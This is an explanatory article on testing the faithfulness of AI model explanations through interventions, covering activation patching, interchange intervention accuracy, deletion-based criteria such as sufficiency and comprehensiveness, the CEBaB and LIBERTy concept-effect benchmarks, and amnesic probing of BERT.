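# Testing Explanations of AI Models by Intervention

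## Why ordinary inputs are not enough to test an explanation

An explanation of an AI model is a claim about why the model gives an output, or about what some part of it does. It may be a sentence ("the classifier relies on what the reviewer says about the food"), a set of scores over the words of a text, an algorithm the model supposedly follows, or a circuit, meaning a subset of the model's components and connections that supposedly carries out a behaviour. The field that produces these explanations is called interpretability. It exists because most current models are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic, and the numbers that govern this arithmetic are set by training rather than by a programmer.

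Anyone with access to a network can print out its activations, the values it computes on the way to an output, and follow the arithmetic from start to finish. But this doesn't answer the questions people have about a model, such as whether it treats all groups fairly. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes this as something of a paradox, because the causal relations between all the parts are known exactly, yet the behaviour remains unexplained in any terms a person could use. A usable explanation has to leave out nearly all of the arithmetic, and what it keeps may be wrong.

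### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that researchers had often confused. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model's output depends on, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. An explanation can easily have one without the other. If developers attach a second program to a model and train it on explanations that people have written, it will learn to produce similar explanations, but nothing in the training ensures that they describe what the model did. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, give two extreme examples. A copy of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful, even though it would convince nobody. An explanation that repeats the reasons its readers would have given would convince everybody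 but have nothing to do with the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg consider an explanation that is plausible but wrong to be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of how the model reached it, and believes the explanation.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right does not test its faithfulness, because people who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help its users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is mistaken. People would make better decisions with this system because the nicer-looking highlights go with the correct answers, but every highlight is false as a statement about what the model used.

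We have to test an explanation against the model itself. The easiest way is an observational test, in which we run the model on inputs as they occur, change nothing, and count how often the explanation fits.

### A classifier that reads only the service

Take 100 restaurant reviews and a classifier that labels each one positive or negative. The classifier goes entirely by the service. If the reviewer praises the service the label is positive, otherwise negative, and the food plays no part. Good restaurants tend to be good at both, so the reviews fall out like this:

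| | Praise for service | No praise for service |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for food | 48 | 3 |
| No praise for food | 2 | 47 |

Somebody now proposes the explanation "it reads food". This explanation is completely wrong, but it gives the correct label on the 48 reviews that praise both and the 47 that praise neither, so it matches the classifier on 95 of the 100 reviews. Most people would take that as strong support and attribute the five misses to the roughness expected of any short explanation.

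To tell the two explanations apart, a tester has to break the link between food and service. For each review, the tester can flip one coin to decide whether the text praises the food and another to decide whether it praises the service, then rewrite the text accordingly. Food and service now agree in about half the reviews, so "it reads food" matches the classifier on about 50 reviews in 100, no better than guessing, while "it reads service" still matches on all 100.

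Collecting more reviews of the original kind would not have done this. The wrong explanation would still match the model on about 9,500 of 10,000 reviews. A larger sample would estimate the 95% match rate more precisely but would not change it, because the overlap comes from what restaurants are like.

Ordinary inputs can sometimes provide a test. Among 10,000 reviews, some 500 are mixed, meaning that the reviewer liked the food or the service but not both. An analyst who singled those out would find that the classifier's output always matches the opinion of the service. But the analyst must already suspect service, and must also assume that mixed reviews don't differ from the others in any other way that matters, when they might well be longer or more hedged. If opinions of food and service agreed in every review, there would be no mixed reviews to single out. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues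 (2026) make the same point about sentiment and topic in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*: nobody can test whether two things vary independently without seeing a case where one changes and the other doesn't.

In real reviews, ratings of different aspects of the same product tend to rise and fall together. *Multi-Dimensional Explanation of Target Variables from Documents* (Antognini, Musat and Faltings, 2019) reports an average correlation of 71.8% between aspect ratings for beers and 63.0% for hotels. To separate the aspects, *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) paid people to edit real restaurant reviews so that only one aspect changed. In the paper's toy example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The paper notes that such pairs "are normally not observed".

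The same problem arises with language models that write an intermediate result before making a decision. The decision may agree with that result even if the model based it directly on the question. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) therefore uses two scores. The first measures whether the decision agrees with the original intermediate result. The second is stricter and also requires the decision to agree with the altered result after experimenters change it.

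### Seeing, doing and imagining

Causal inference, the study of how to draw causal conclusions from data, offers a general account of what went wrong. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts questions into three levels and argues that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

Association is the lowest level. It is typically written p(y | x), the probability of y among the cases where x happens to hold. In the table, the classifier labels 48 of the 51 reviews that praise the food positive, so the probability of a positive label given praise for food is about 94%. Without praise for food, the probability is 2 in 49, or about 4%, so praise for food appears to determine the label.

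For an intervention, we write p(y | do(x)), the probability of y when somebody makes x true, whether or not it would have been true otherwise. If we edit all 100 reviews to praise the food, without changing what they say about the service, 50 come out positive. The same number come out positive if we edit them all so that they do not praise the food, so the gap of 90 percentage points disappears.

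*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) uses an espresso machine to illustrate the difference between observing and intervening. The machine's gauge reliably indicates the pressure in the boiler, but if someone breaks the gauge and forces the needle to zero, the pressure doesn't change.

The two quantities differ in the review case because of confounding. A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the effect, so they move together even if neither acts on the other. Kaddour and colleagues describe a doctor who gives expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to patients who are nearly well. Even if the treatments work equally well, the expensive one will be associated with worse outcomes, because the patient's condition affects both the prescription and the result. For the classifier, the confounder is how well the restaurant is run. It affects what diners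 write about both the food and the service, and it affects the label through the service.

Pearl concludes that passive observation alone cannot yield interventional quantities "regardless of how big the data". An analyst who also knows the causal structure and has measured every confounder can use standard formulas to recover the effect of an intervention from observations. The analyst with the 500 mixed reviews was in effect relying on this. But if a confounder is hidden and the known structure offers no other way around it, Kaddour and colleagues warn that no amount of data will isolate the effect. When a network takes in free text, it is a lot to assume that the analyst has a complete list of everything in the text that might matter.

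The top level is the counterfactual, which concerns a single case that has already happened, such as whether a review labeled positive would still have been labeled positive if the food had been bad. Averages over many interventions do not settle this. For example, a classifier might label a review positive whenever its opinions of the food and the service agree. If 50 of 100 reviews praise the service and the rest criticize it, the classifier will label 50 positive whether all 100 are edited to praise the food or to criticize it. The average effect of food is zero, but changing a review's praise of the food to criticism always flips its label.

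### What a network makes possible

In medicine the third level is mostly out of reach, because nobody can observe how a patient who received a drug would have done without it. In a network, the same input through the same weights gives the same internal values, apart from any randomness the operators add on purpose. An experimenter can therefore run one review twice, change a single number the second time, and attribute the whole difference in the output to that number. The experimenter can also read or overwrite any activation, which is better access than experimenters have in almost any other science.

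Joshi and colleagues, who want interpretability claims to name their causal target, are more cautious. They say interventional evidence takes a lot of work to gather, because a thorough study needs many runs and people to label the results, and they regard counterfactual claims about models as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. But a single run takes little work, and when a claim names an exact change to an exact activation, rerunning the model with that change shows whether the claim is true. Their caution is more justified when the claim names a concept. For example, "The model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful" does not specify which numbers to overwrite, or with what.

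The hard part of testing an explanation by intervention is choosing the change and knowing what result to expect. The basic tools differ mainly in how they do these two things.

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average, or a value from another input. For example, a language model continues "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If setting one component's activation to zero makes "Rome" much less likely, that component contributed to the answer.

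The ablation does not show what the component was doing. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that the model's activations on this prompt carry the facts that the sentence is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence states a location. An ablation can hurt the answer by destroying any of these facts. They add that zero is an arbitrary replacement value for activations, and consider the average slightly more principled.

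An *interchange intervention*, also called activation patching, is more selective. The experimenter runs the model on one input but replaces a chosen activation with its value from another input. For example, the experimenter can save an activation from a run on "The year after 2000 is" and substitute it for the corresponding activation in a run on "The year after 2023 is". If the answer changes from 2024 to 2001, the activation carried the year.

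The swap that changed the answer from 2024 to 2001 could mean that the activation carries the whole year or only its last two digits, because the years in both prompts start with the same two digits. Taking the activation from "The year after 1987 is" separates these possibilities. The answer should now be 1988 if the activation carries the whole year, and 2088 if it carries only the last two digits. The point Heimersheim and Nanda stress most is that a swap tests only the difference between the two prompts, and its result holds only for the kind of prompts used.

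A swap that doesn't change the output is harder to interpret. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a component that responds only when two earlier components both carry the right signal. Patching the right signal into just one of them leaves the output the same, although both matter. *PatchLens* (2026), which presents the technique to non-specialists, concludes too quickly that an unchanged output means the relevant information was elsewhere.

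*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the model gives the output the explanation predicts. If the explanation is "this activation carries the year", and the model outputs the year that follows the swapped-in year in 90 of 100 swaps between year prompts, the IIA is 90%.

The Stanford AI Lab post gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. The proposed explanation is that it first adds the leading two and stores their sum in one particular hidden value. On 1, 3, 5 the network gives 9. On 4, 5, 6 it gives 15, and the hidden value should be 4 + 5 = 9. If the explanation is right, copying that value into the run on 1, 3, 5 should give 9 + 5 = 14, which is not the correct total for either input. If the hidden value instead held the sum of the last two numbers, the same swap would give 1 + 11 = 12. Ordinary inputs can't distinguish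 these explanations, because both predict the correct total every time.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives a more extreme example. Its toy network takes two true-or-false values and gets all four possible inputs right, so an observational test of its outputs has no inputs left to try. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables, each with 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 possible swaps. Six of these swaps give an output that the algorithm does not predict, so the IIA is 26 out of 32, or 81.25%.

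A score of this kind fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. They argued that every explanation is an approximation and that a determined critic can always find a counterexample. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes IIA as a graded measure, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses it as the measure of faithfulness. The 2025 paper also notes that causal abstraction, the formal theory of matching an algorithm to a network, does not specify which interventions to run. An IIA of 90% therefore applies only to the swaps that the researchers chose to test.

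### Changing the input and changing an activation

An interventional test can act at different points between the world and the model's output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes restaurant reviews with a single causal model, in which the quality of the food and service affects the text, the text affects the network's internal values, and those values affect its rating. Editing a review changes the text, which the network then processes as usual, while swapping an activation changes one internal value and leaves the text as it was.

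If changing what a review says about the service flips the label, the output depends on service, but the test doesn't show where in the network that dependence runs. Swapping an activation between two reviews can show that the activation is a mediator, an internal variable through which the service affects the label. But the swap can't show that the activation represents service rather than, say, general politeness, unless the two reviews differ only in service.

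Deleting words from a review may leave text that is no longer a sentence. A classifier's confidence can then fall because the input is off-distribution, unlike anything it meets in normal operation, and Lyu and colleagues caution against treating such a fall as proof that the missing words mattered. Overwriting activations carries the same risk, which is harder to notice because nobody can tell by looking at several thousand numbers that they make no sense. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem in its definition of faithfulness. The definition requires that an explanation's scores predict the effects of a stated family of interventions within a stated tolerance, and that the model's training covered the altered states those interventions create. Few existing models would meet the second condition for arbitrary edits to their activations. Interchange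 interventions tend to produce less unusual states than setting values to zero, since the swapped-in value occurred on a real input, although the activations around it came from a different one.

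## Explaining a text classifier: deleting words and changing concepts

Many explanations of text classifiers score each word by how much it contributed to the output. Few people want to read the whole list, so developers often present only the highest-scoring words as the reason for the output. Researchers call this selection a rationale. If a classifier labels "Our waiter was friendly but the soup was cold" as positive, the rationale might be the word "friendly".

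### Two deletion tests

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark for rationales. Its seven datasets include passages that people marked as support for each label. Matching those passages shows only that a rationale is plausible, so *ERASER* also has two measures of faithfulness, called sufficiency and comprehensiveness. For both, the tester runs the model again on an altered text.

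Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give the formulas. Let s(x) be the probability that the model assigns to its chosen label on the text x, and let R be the rationale. Then:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

Suppose the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 on the full sentence, 0.90 on the word "friendly" alone, and 0.40 on the sentence without "friendly". Sufficiency is 0.05, and a low value is good because it means the rationale alone nearly reproduces the output. Comprehensiveness is 0.55, and a high value is good because it means removing the word greatly lowers the output.

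Long rationales have an advantage on both measures. A rationale made of the entire text always has a sufficiency of 0, and deleting it leaves the model with no text. As Shanklin and colleagues describe, the benchmark can also average each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, so that every method selects the same number of words.

The two measures can also contradict each other. Suppose a model scores a text 1 if it contains word A or word B, and 0 otherwise. A text contains both words, and the proposed rationale is "A". Word A alone still scores 1, so sufficiency is 1 − 1 = 0, which is perfect. The text without A still contains B and also scores 1, so comprehensiveness is 1 − 1 = 0, the worst possible result for this model.

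| Model | Rationale | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | 0 | 0 |
| A or B | C | 1 | 0 |
| A or B | A, B | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | A | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | A, B | 0 | 1 |

Both tests are working correctly. A is enough for this output, but the output would have been the same without A. The rationale "A" could mean either that A is enough or that the output would have been different without it. For a model that needs both words, the results for "A" reverse, because A alone is not enough and removing it changes the output. Listing both words gives perfect scores for either model, so a reader who sees "A, B" can't tell whether the model needs both words or whether one would be enough.

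Real reviews often contain this kind of redundancy. A diner who calls the waiter friendly may say a few lines later that the staff were attentive. If a classifier relies only on comments about service, deleting either phrase alone could leave its label unchanged.

### When deletion leaves nonsense

To measure sufficiency on a 300-word review with a 5% rationale, the tester gives the classifier only 15 scattered words. This input is unlike the text the classifier was trained on, but the classifier still outputs a probability.

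Suppose a classifier's confidence drops by 0.3 whenever a text stops being grammatical, whichever words are missing. Any rationale whose removal makes a sentence ungrammatical would then have a comprehensiveness of about 0.3, even if the classifier ignores those words in ordinary reviews. A tester can delete random words as a control and subtract the resulting drop in confidence, but this corrects only for average damage. Losing a verb usually damages a sentence more than losing an adjective, so an explanation method that tends to highlight verbs would still score higher than it should.

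Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). The tester removes from both the training and test examples the features that an explanation method ranks highest, then trains a new model on what is left. If the new model is much less accurate than the original, the explanation method found features that mattered. The gaps are no longer off-distribution, because the new model was trained on examples that contain them.

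However, the retrained model is different from the one being explained. In the earlier example, the classifier went entirely by praise for service, which agreed with praise for food in 95 of 100 reviews. Suppose an explanation method correctly identifies the service words. If a tester removes them from every review and trains a new classifier on the same labels, the new classifier will use food instead and be right on 95 of the 100 reviews. Accuracy falls by only five points, so the service words look almost irrelevant, although the original classifier used nothing else.

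ROAR therefore measures how much information about the label disappears along with the chosen words. This is useful to know about a dataset, but it doesn't show which of several overlapping clues a particular model relies on. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their comparison of criteria because it intervenes on the model, whereas the criteria they study change only the model's input.

### Choosing a criterion

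Shanklin and colleagues describe a faithfulness criterion by three choices. The tester has to decide which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the results into one number. In symbols, the faithfulness of an explanation e is

Faith(e; x, s) = 𝒜 [ℓ(ω; s)], with ω drawn from ν

where ν is a distribution over comparisons, ℓ scores the model's response in each comparison, and 𝒜 combines the scores, usually by averaging.

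Comprehensiveness uses a single comparison, the text without R, and a large drop is good. Sufficiency uses R alone, and a small drop is good. Another criterion, infidelity, tests numerical scores rather than a selection of words. The tester makes many small changes to the input, uses the scores to predict how far each change will move the output, and averages the squared errors. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published criteria in this form.

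They also prove that these three criteria can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four features and a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. An explanation consisting of exactly those four numbers has an infidelity of 0, but if the tester keeps only its top two features, the score collapses from 20 to 1. Two other explanations, which put different features on top, do better on the deletion tests:

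| Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each criterion has a different winner. Shanklin and colleagues argue that each criterion computes its own quantity exactly, so the criteria are not imperfect measures of a single quantity. They also doubt that the criteria reflect rival ideas of faithfulness, since every criterion tests whether a claim about the model agrees with the model's outputs. The criteria differ in which claim they test. A list of words or scores doesn't contain a definite claim whose accuracy can be judged, so they conclude that the claim has to come from what people use the explanation for.

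Their case study is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to state the "principal reasons" for the refusal. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting these reasons with a version of Shapley values. The method divides the difference between the applicant's score and an approved applicant's score among the factors. It switches factors from one applicant's values to the other's and averages the effect of each switch over every possible order of switching them.

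Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with a short credit history and heavy use of available credit. Together these raise the model's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, each independently. The Shapley method divides the 4 equally between the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the credit use entry was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

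Such notices exist partly to help applicants find mistakes and improve their applications, which counts against the Shapley ranking. But ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone doesn't always work either. As in the "A or B" model, if two factors are bad and either is enough to trigger a penalty, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither gets any credit.

However, purpose is not a complete answer, because even in the credit case Shanklin and colleagues end with competing considerations and no rule for weighing them.

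If an explanation has no single use, a tester can report both measures and state which claim each supports. A company should name its criterion before seeing the results, because otherwise it may pick one that its explanation passes.

### The causal effect of a concept

The credit procedure replaces one applicant's value with another's rather than deleting it, so the result is still a readable application. The equivalent for text is to rewrite it so that a concept, such as the quality of the service, takes a different value.

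Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, define the effect of such a change at two levels. Let f(x) be the list of probabilities that the model gives to the possible labels, and let the concept C change from c to c′. The average effect is

CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

and the effect on an individual text x is

ICaCE = f(x rewritten with C = c′) − f(x)

where everything that the change in C doesn't affect stays as it was. If making the service bad lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.9 to 0.2, the individual effect is −0.7 on "positive" and +0.7 on "negative". The average can hide such effects, as it did for the classifier that looks only at whether the opinions of food and service agree.

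CausaLM (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) estimates these effects without rewriting any text. It trains a second version of the language model whose internal representation no longer carries the concept, then compares the two versions' predictions. This has the same weakness as ROAR, because the second version has different weights.

For CEBaB, Abraham and colleagues paid people to edit restaurant reviews, so the dataset already includes the rewritten text. A tester runs the classifier on a review and its edited version and takes the difference between the outputs as the reference effect. The explanation method has to estimate this effect without seeing the edited version. The method's error is the mean of three distances between the estimated and reference effects: the difference in direction, the difference in size, and the straight-line distance.

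For example, if the reference effect is (−0.7, +0.7) and the method estimates (−0.4, +0.4), the direction matches exactly and the other two distances are both about 0.42, so the error is about 0.28. An estimate of (+0.7, −0.7) has the right size but the opposite direction, and its error is about 1.33.

According to Toker and colleagues, many popular explanation methods estimated the effects in CEBaB poorly and often did no better than a naive baseline. To estimate how bad service would change the classifier's output for a review, such a baseline finds another review with bad service and similar opinions on everything else, then takes the difference between the classifier's outputs for the two reviews. Researchers also use concept edits to check the reasons language models give for their answers.

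### Why human edits are an imperfect reference

An editor asked to change a restaurant review so that it describes bad service will usually change a few words and leave the rest alone. A diner who had received bad service might have written a different review, one that was also harsher about the food. Toker and colleagues therefore regard a human edit as only an approximation of the review the diner would have written.

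Toker and colleagues suspect that CEBaB's use of human edits has distorted earlier results. In 2023, Gat and colleagues found that the best explanations on CEBaB came from asking a large language model to edit the review and running the classifier on the result. Toker and colleagues point out that a language model makes the same kind of minimal edit as a person, especially when the text is short and simple. In their view, a high score on CEBaB shows how well a method imitates human editing.

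This claim is slightly too strong. The difference between a classifier's outputs on a review and on its edited version is a real effect of that edit on that classifier, whoever wrote the edit. It may not be the effect of the concept, though, because that depends on whether other things should change along with the concept or stay fixed.

### Generating pairs from a causal model

LIBERTy replaces the human editor with a structural causal model, a set of equations in which each variable depends on its causes and a random term. In the dataset of job applications, for instance, the equation for work experience is

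experience = 0.5 × age group + 0.3 × education + noise

rounded to 0, 1 or 2. Take an applicant in the middle age group (1) with a bachelor's degree (1) and a noise term of 0.2. The sum is 1.0, which stands for 6 to 10 years of experience. To find out what would have happened with a doctorate (3), the program keeps the noise at 0.2 and recomputes. The sum is now 1.6, which rounds to 2 and stands for 11 to 25 years. The change in education has carried through to experience, and it can carry through to certificates and volunteering in the same way.

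GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, then writes a personal statement from each set of values. It always picks its most likely next word, because random choices would introduce differences unrelated to the concept. This setting alone produces repetitive text, so GPT-4o also receives a persona, with details such as motivations and skills, and a template taken from the structure of a real document. Both versions of a statement use the same persona and template.

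Toker and colleagues built three datasets this way:

| Dataset | Text | The classifier predicts | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview between a nurse and a human resources officer | No violence, verbal or physical | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 |
| CV screening | Personal statement for a job | Quality of the applicant, in three grades | 998 |

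The texts average over 300 words. The causal graph for workplace violence is based on a study of nurses in Minnesota, and the one for CVs is inspired by US labour statistics. In the disease dataset, the causation runs the other way, from the label to the symptoms, so changing a symptom in the text doesn't change the true disease.

### Which explanation methods did best

Some explanation methods give importance scores on an arbitrary scale, so their distance from the true effect is meaningless. Toker and colleagues therefore add a measure called order-faithfulness. The tester takes two possible changes to the same text and checks, for each label, whether the explanation ranks the changes in the same order as their true effects on the model's output. Suppose bad service lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.7 and bad food lowers it by 0.1. An explanation that scores them −30 and −5 has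 the order right. Order-faithfulness is the share of comparisons that the explanation orders correctly, so random guessing would score about 0.5, ignoring ties.

They tested eight methods on five models. They trained three small models on the generated texts, while the other two, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, worked from instructions alone. Most of the methods use matching, like the naive baseline for CEBaB, but differ in how they decide which texts are similar.

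| Method | Error (low is good) | Order-faithfulness, single texts | Order-faithfulness, whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching by an encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Matching by predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Matching by predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Matching by a general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Matching by an encoder without task training | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
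| Edits by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Erasing the concept from internal values | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Concept attribution scores | – | – | 0.41 |

The erasure results cover only the disease dataset and the three trained models, and the attribution method also ran only on open models, so the rows for these two methods are not strictly comparable with the others.

The winning method uses an encoder, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers, trained to predict the same label as the classifiers. Part of the method's lead may come from the encoder's similarity to one of the three trained classifiers, since both are versions of DeBERTa. The method's error is 0.16 on that classifier, compared with 0.39 on Qwen 2.5, another of the trained classifiers, and 0.48 on GPT-4o. On GPT-4o it only narrowly beats the next-best method, whose error is 0.52.

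Language-model edits fell from first place on CEBaB to near the bottom, and they ranked the effects on single texts no better than chance. Toker and colleagues take this as support for their suspicion about imitation. The editing model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, also had a harder task than the matching methods. It had to predict how a change in education would affect everything else in an artificial world whose equations it was not given, while the matching methods used 500 texts from that world.

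The choice of prompt may also have made the edits slightly worse. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts and used the one they describe as the best, which names the concepts that may change as a consequence and holds fixed those that influence both the target concept and the text. In their comparison, a prompt that lists all the other concepts did better, with an error of 0.54 against 0.57 and an order-faithfulness of 0.58 against 0.54. A gain of that size would still leave the edits behind the best of the matching methods.

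Even the best explanations missed things an auditor would want to know. Work experience, education and race were the three concepts that most influenced GPT-4o's ratings of CVs. The winning method's top three had age in place of race, and the top three from the language-model edits had socioeconomic status instead.

In LIBERTy's equations, race influences education, so changing an applicant's race can also change the degree on the CV. The measured effect includes both changes, so the GPT-4o result doesn't show that the model reacts to the mention of race. An auditor who wants to know whether the model treats otherwise identical applicants differently because of race needs an edit that changes race and holds education fixed. A CEBaB-style edit is the better reference for that purpose.

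Toker and colleagues also report that the proprietary model, GPT-4o, is much less sensitive to demographic concepts, which they think is probably due to later training against bias. Their results only partly support this. When race changes in the nurse interviews, GPT-4o's predictions move more than those of any other model (0.724, against a true effect of 0.484). Both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are also less sensitive than the trained models to headache and weakness, which are not demographic concepts. The two models may be less sensitive just because they weren't trained on the generated data.

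### What synthetic text leaves untested

Thirteen annotators checked samples of the generated text. On a scale with a maximum of 5, they rated its fluency 4.85 and the plausibility that the same person wrote both versions in a pair 4.44. They found 94.2% of the intended concept values in the texts, but only 84.7% in the CVs. A classifier can't respond to a concept that is missing from the text, so some of the measured effects for CVs are probably too small.

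The generator can also change more than the intended concept. In one pair from Toker and colleagues, an applicant's socioeconomic status changes from low to medium while her age, education and experience stay the same. However, only the second statement mentions opportunities to lead teams. If a classifier rates the second applicant higher, the reference effect includes the whole difference as an effect of socioeconomic status, even if the classifier responded to the mention of leadership. This is correct by Toker and colleagues' definition, because they treat GPT-4o as part of the process that generates the text. But a reader who wants to know what the classifier responds to would consider the mention of leadership a confounder.

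LIBERTy argues that synthetic text is enough because an explanation has to be faithful to the model, whether or not the world behind the text is real. This is a good defence of the invented equations but a less convincing one of the writing, because the prompts tell GPT-4o to state every concept explicitly. One applicant writes about "my medium socioeconomic background", which hardly anyone would put in a real application. People reveal such things through a school, an address or a hobby, and LIBERTy does not test whether an explanation method can trace a model's output to such hints.

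The ranking of methods already changed once, when researchers moved from short human reviews to long generated documents. Matching's success on CVs that GPT-4o wrote is therefore only weak evidence that it would work well on CVs that people wrote.

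## Information a model carries but may not use: probes and neuron labels

Researchers have to examine a model's activations to find out what it computes on the way to its output. A common tool for this is the probe, a small classifier trained to read some property of the input from those activations.

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, represents each word of a sentence as a vector of 768 numbers. To test whether these vectors carry the word's part of speech, a researcher trains a linear classifier to predict it from the vector, using a large set of words that linguists have tagged as nouns, verbs and so on. This classifier, called a probe, is right about 92% of the time on new words, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common tag.

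The probe shows that someone can extract the part of speech from the vector, but not that BERT uses it to make predictions. The vector may carry only something correlated with the property. If the restaurant classifier that relies entirely on service stored only its rating of the service, a probe for food could still be right on 95 of the 100 reviews. The property may also be present in the vector without the rest of the network using it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) cites work by Ravichander and others showing that models encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require. Finally, the probe may have learned the property during its own training. Hewitt and Liang gave each word a fixed but meaningless label and found that probes often learned these labels well, because a probe can identify the word from its vector and memorise the label that goes with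 it.

### Erasing a property

Elazar and colleagues turn the probe into an interventional test. If BERT uses a property to predict words, then erasing the property from its vectors should make the predictions worse.

They begin by training a linear probe, which bases its decision on how far a vector x points in some direction w. With w scaled to length 1, this distance is w·x, and the following step removes it:

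x′ = x − (w·x)w

Since w·w = 1, the new vector has w·x′ = w·x − w·x = 0. For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), then w·x = 2 and x′ = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along w. All words now have the same value in this direction, so the probe can't distinguish them. When the property has more than two classes, the probe has a direction for each class, and the step removes all of those directions.

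Removing one direction is rarely enough, because a new probe trained on the altered vectors usually finds another direction that predicts the property. The researchers remove that one too and repeat until a new probe does no more than one percentage point better than guessing the most common class. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They then pass the altered vectors to BERT's output layer and count how often it still predicts the correct word. Because any damage to a vector can hurt the predictions, they also remove the same number of random directions from the original vectors as a control.

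In the first experiment, the word to be predicted is visible in the input, and BERT normally gets 94% of the words right.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (most common class) | Words correct after erasure | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 738 | 76.0 (11.4) | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5 (13.2) | 12.3 | 56.5 |
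| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3 (31.8) | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 (86.1) | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 (58.5) | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Erasing part-of-speech information (12 classes) lowers BERT's prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowers it by about 4, so BERT appears to use that information. A probe can read phrase boundaries fairly well, yet erasing them makes the predictions slightly better. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have already used the boundary information in an earlier layer.

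When they hid the word so that BERT had to predict it from context, erasing information about where phrases start and end lowered its score by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for erasing random directions. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries a little to predict a hidden word, even if it doesn't need them to repeat a visible one.

Elazar and colleagues also report almost no correlation between how well a probe detects a property and how much erasing that property lowers the model's performance. This is weak evidence, because they tested only six properties and the number of directions removed ranged from 22 to 738. The result for phrase boundaries is more persuasive, because a single property that a probe detects well but the model doesn't use is enough to show that we can't infer use from a probe's success.

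The evidence that BERT uses part of speech is stronger than the table suggests, because its mistakes are those one would expect if it had lost that information. With the word hidden, erasing the 12-class part of speech lowered accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4% and on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. Random removal had almost no effect on determiners. In sentences the researchers inspected, BERT predicted "rotate" in place of "and", and "final" in place of "a", after the erasure. Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, the number of noun or verb predictions rose from 200 to 3,982.

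### Removing too much or too little

INLP removes only what a linear probe can find. When Elazar and colleagues erased the part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, without masking the word, probes on later layers could still read it, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. The information had survived in a form the linear probe missed, and later layers made it readable again. A small drop in performance after an erasure can therefore mean either that the model doesn't use the property or that the erasure failed.

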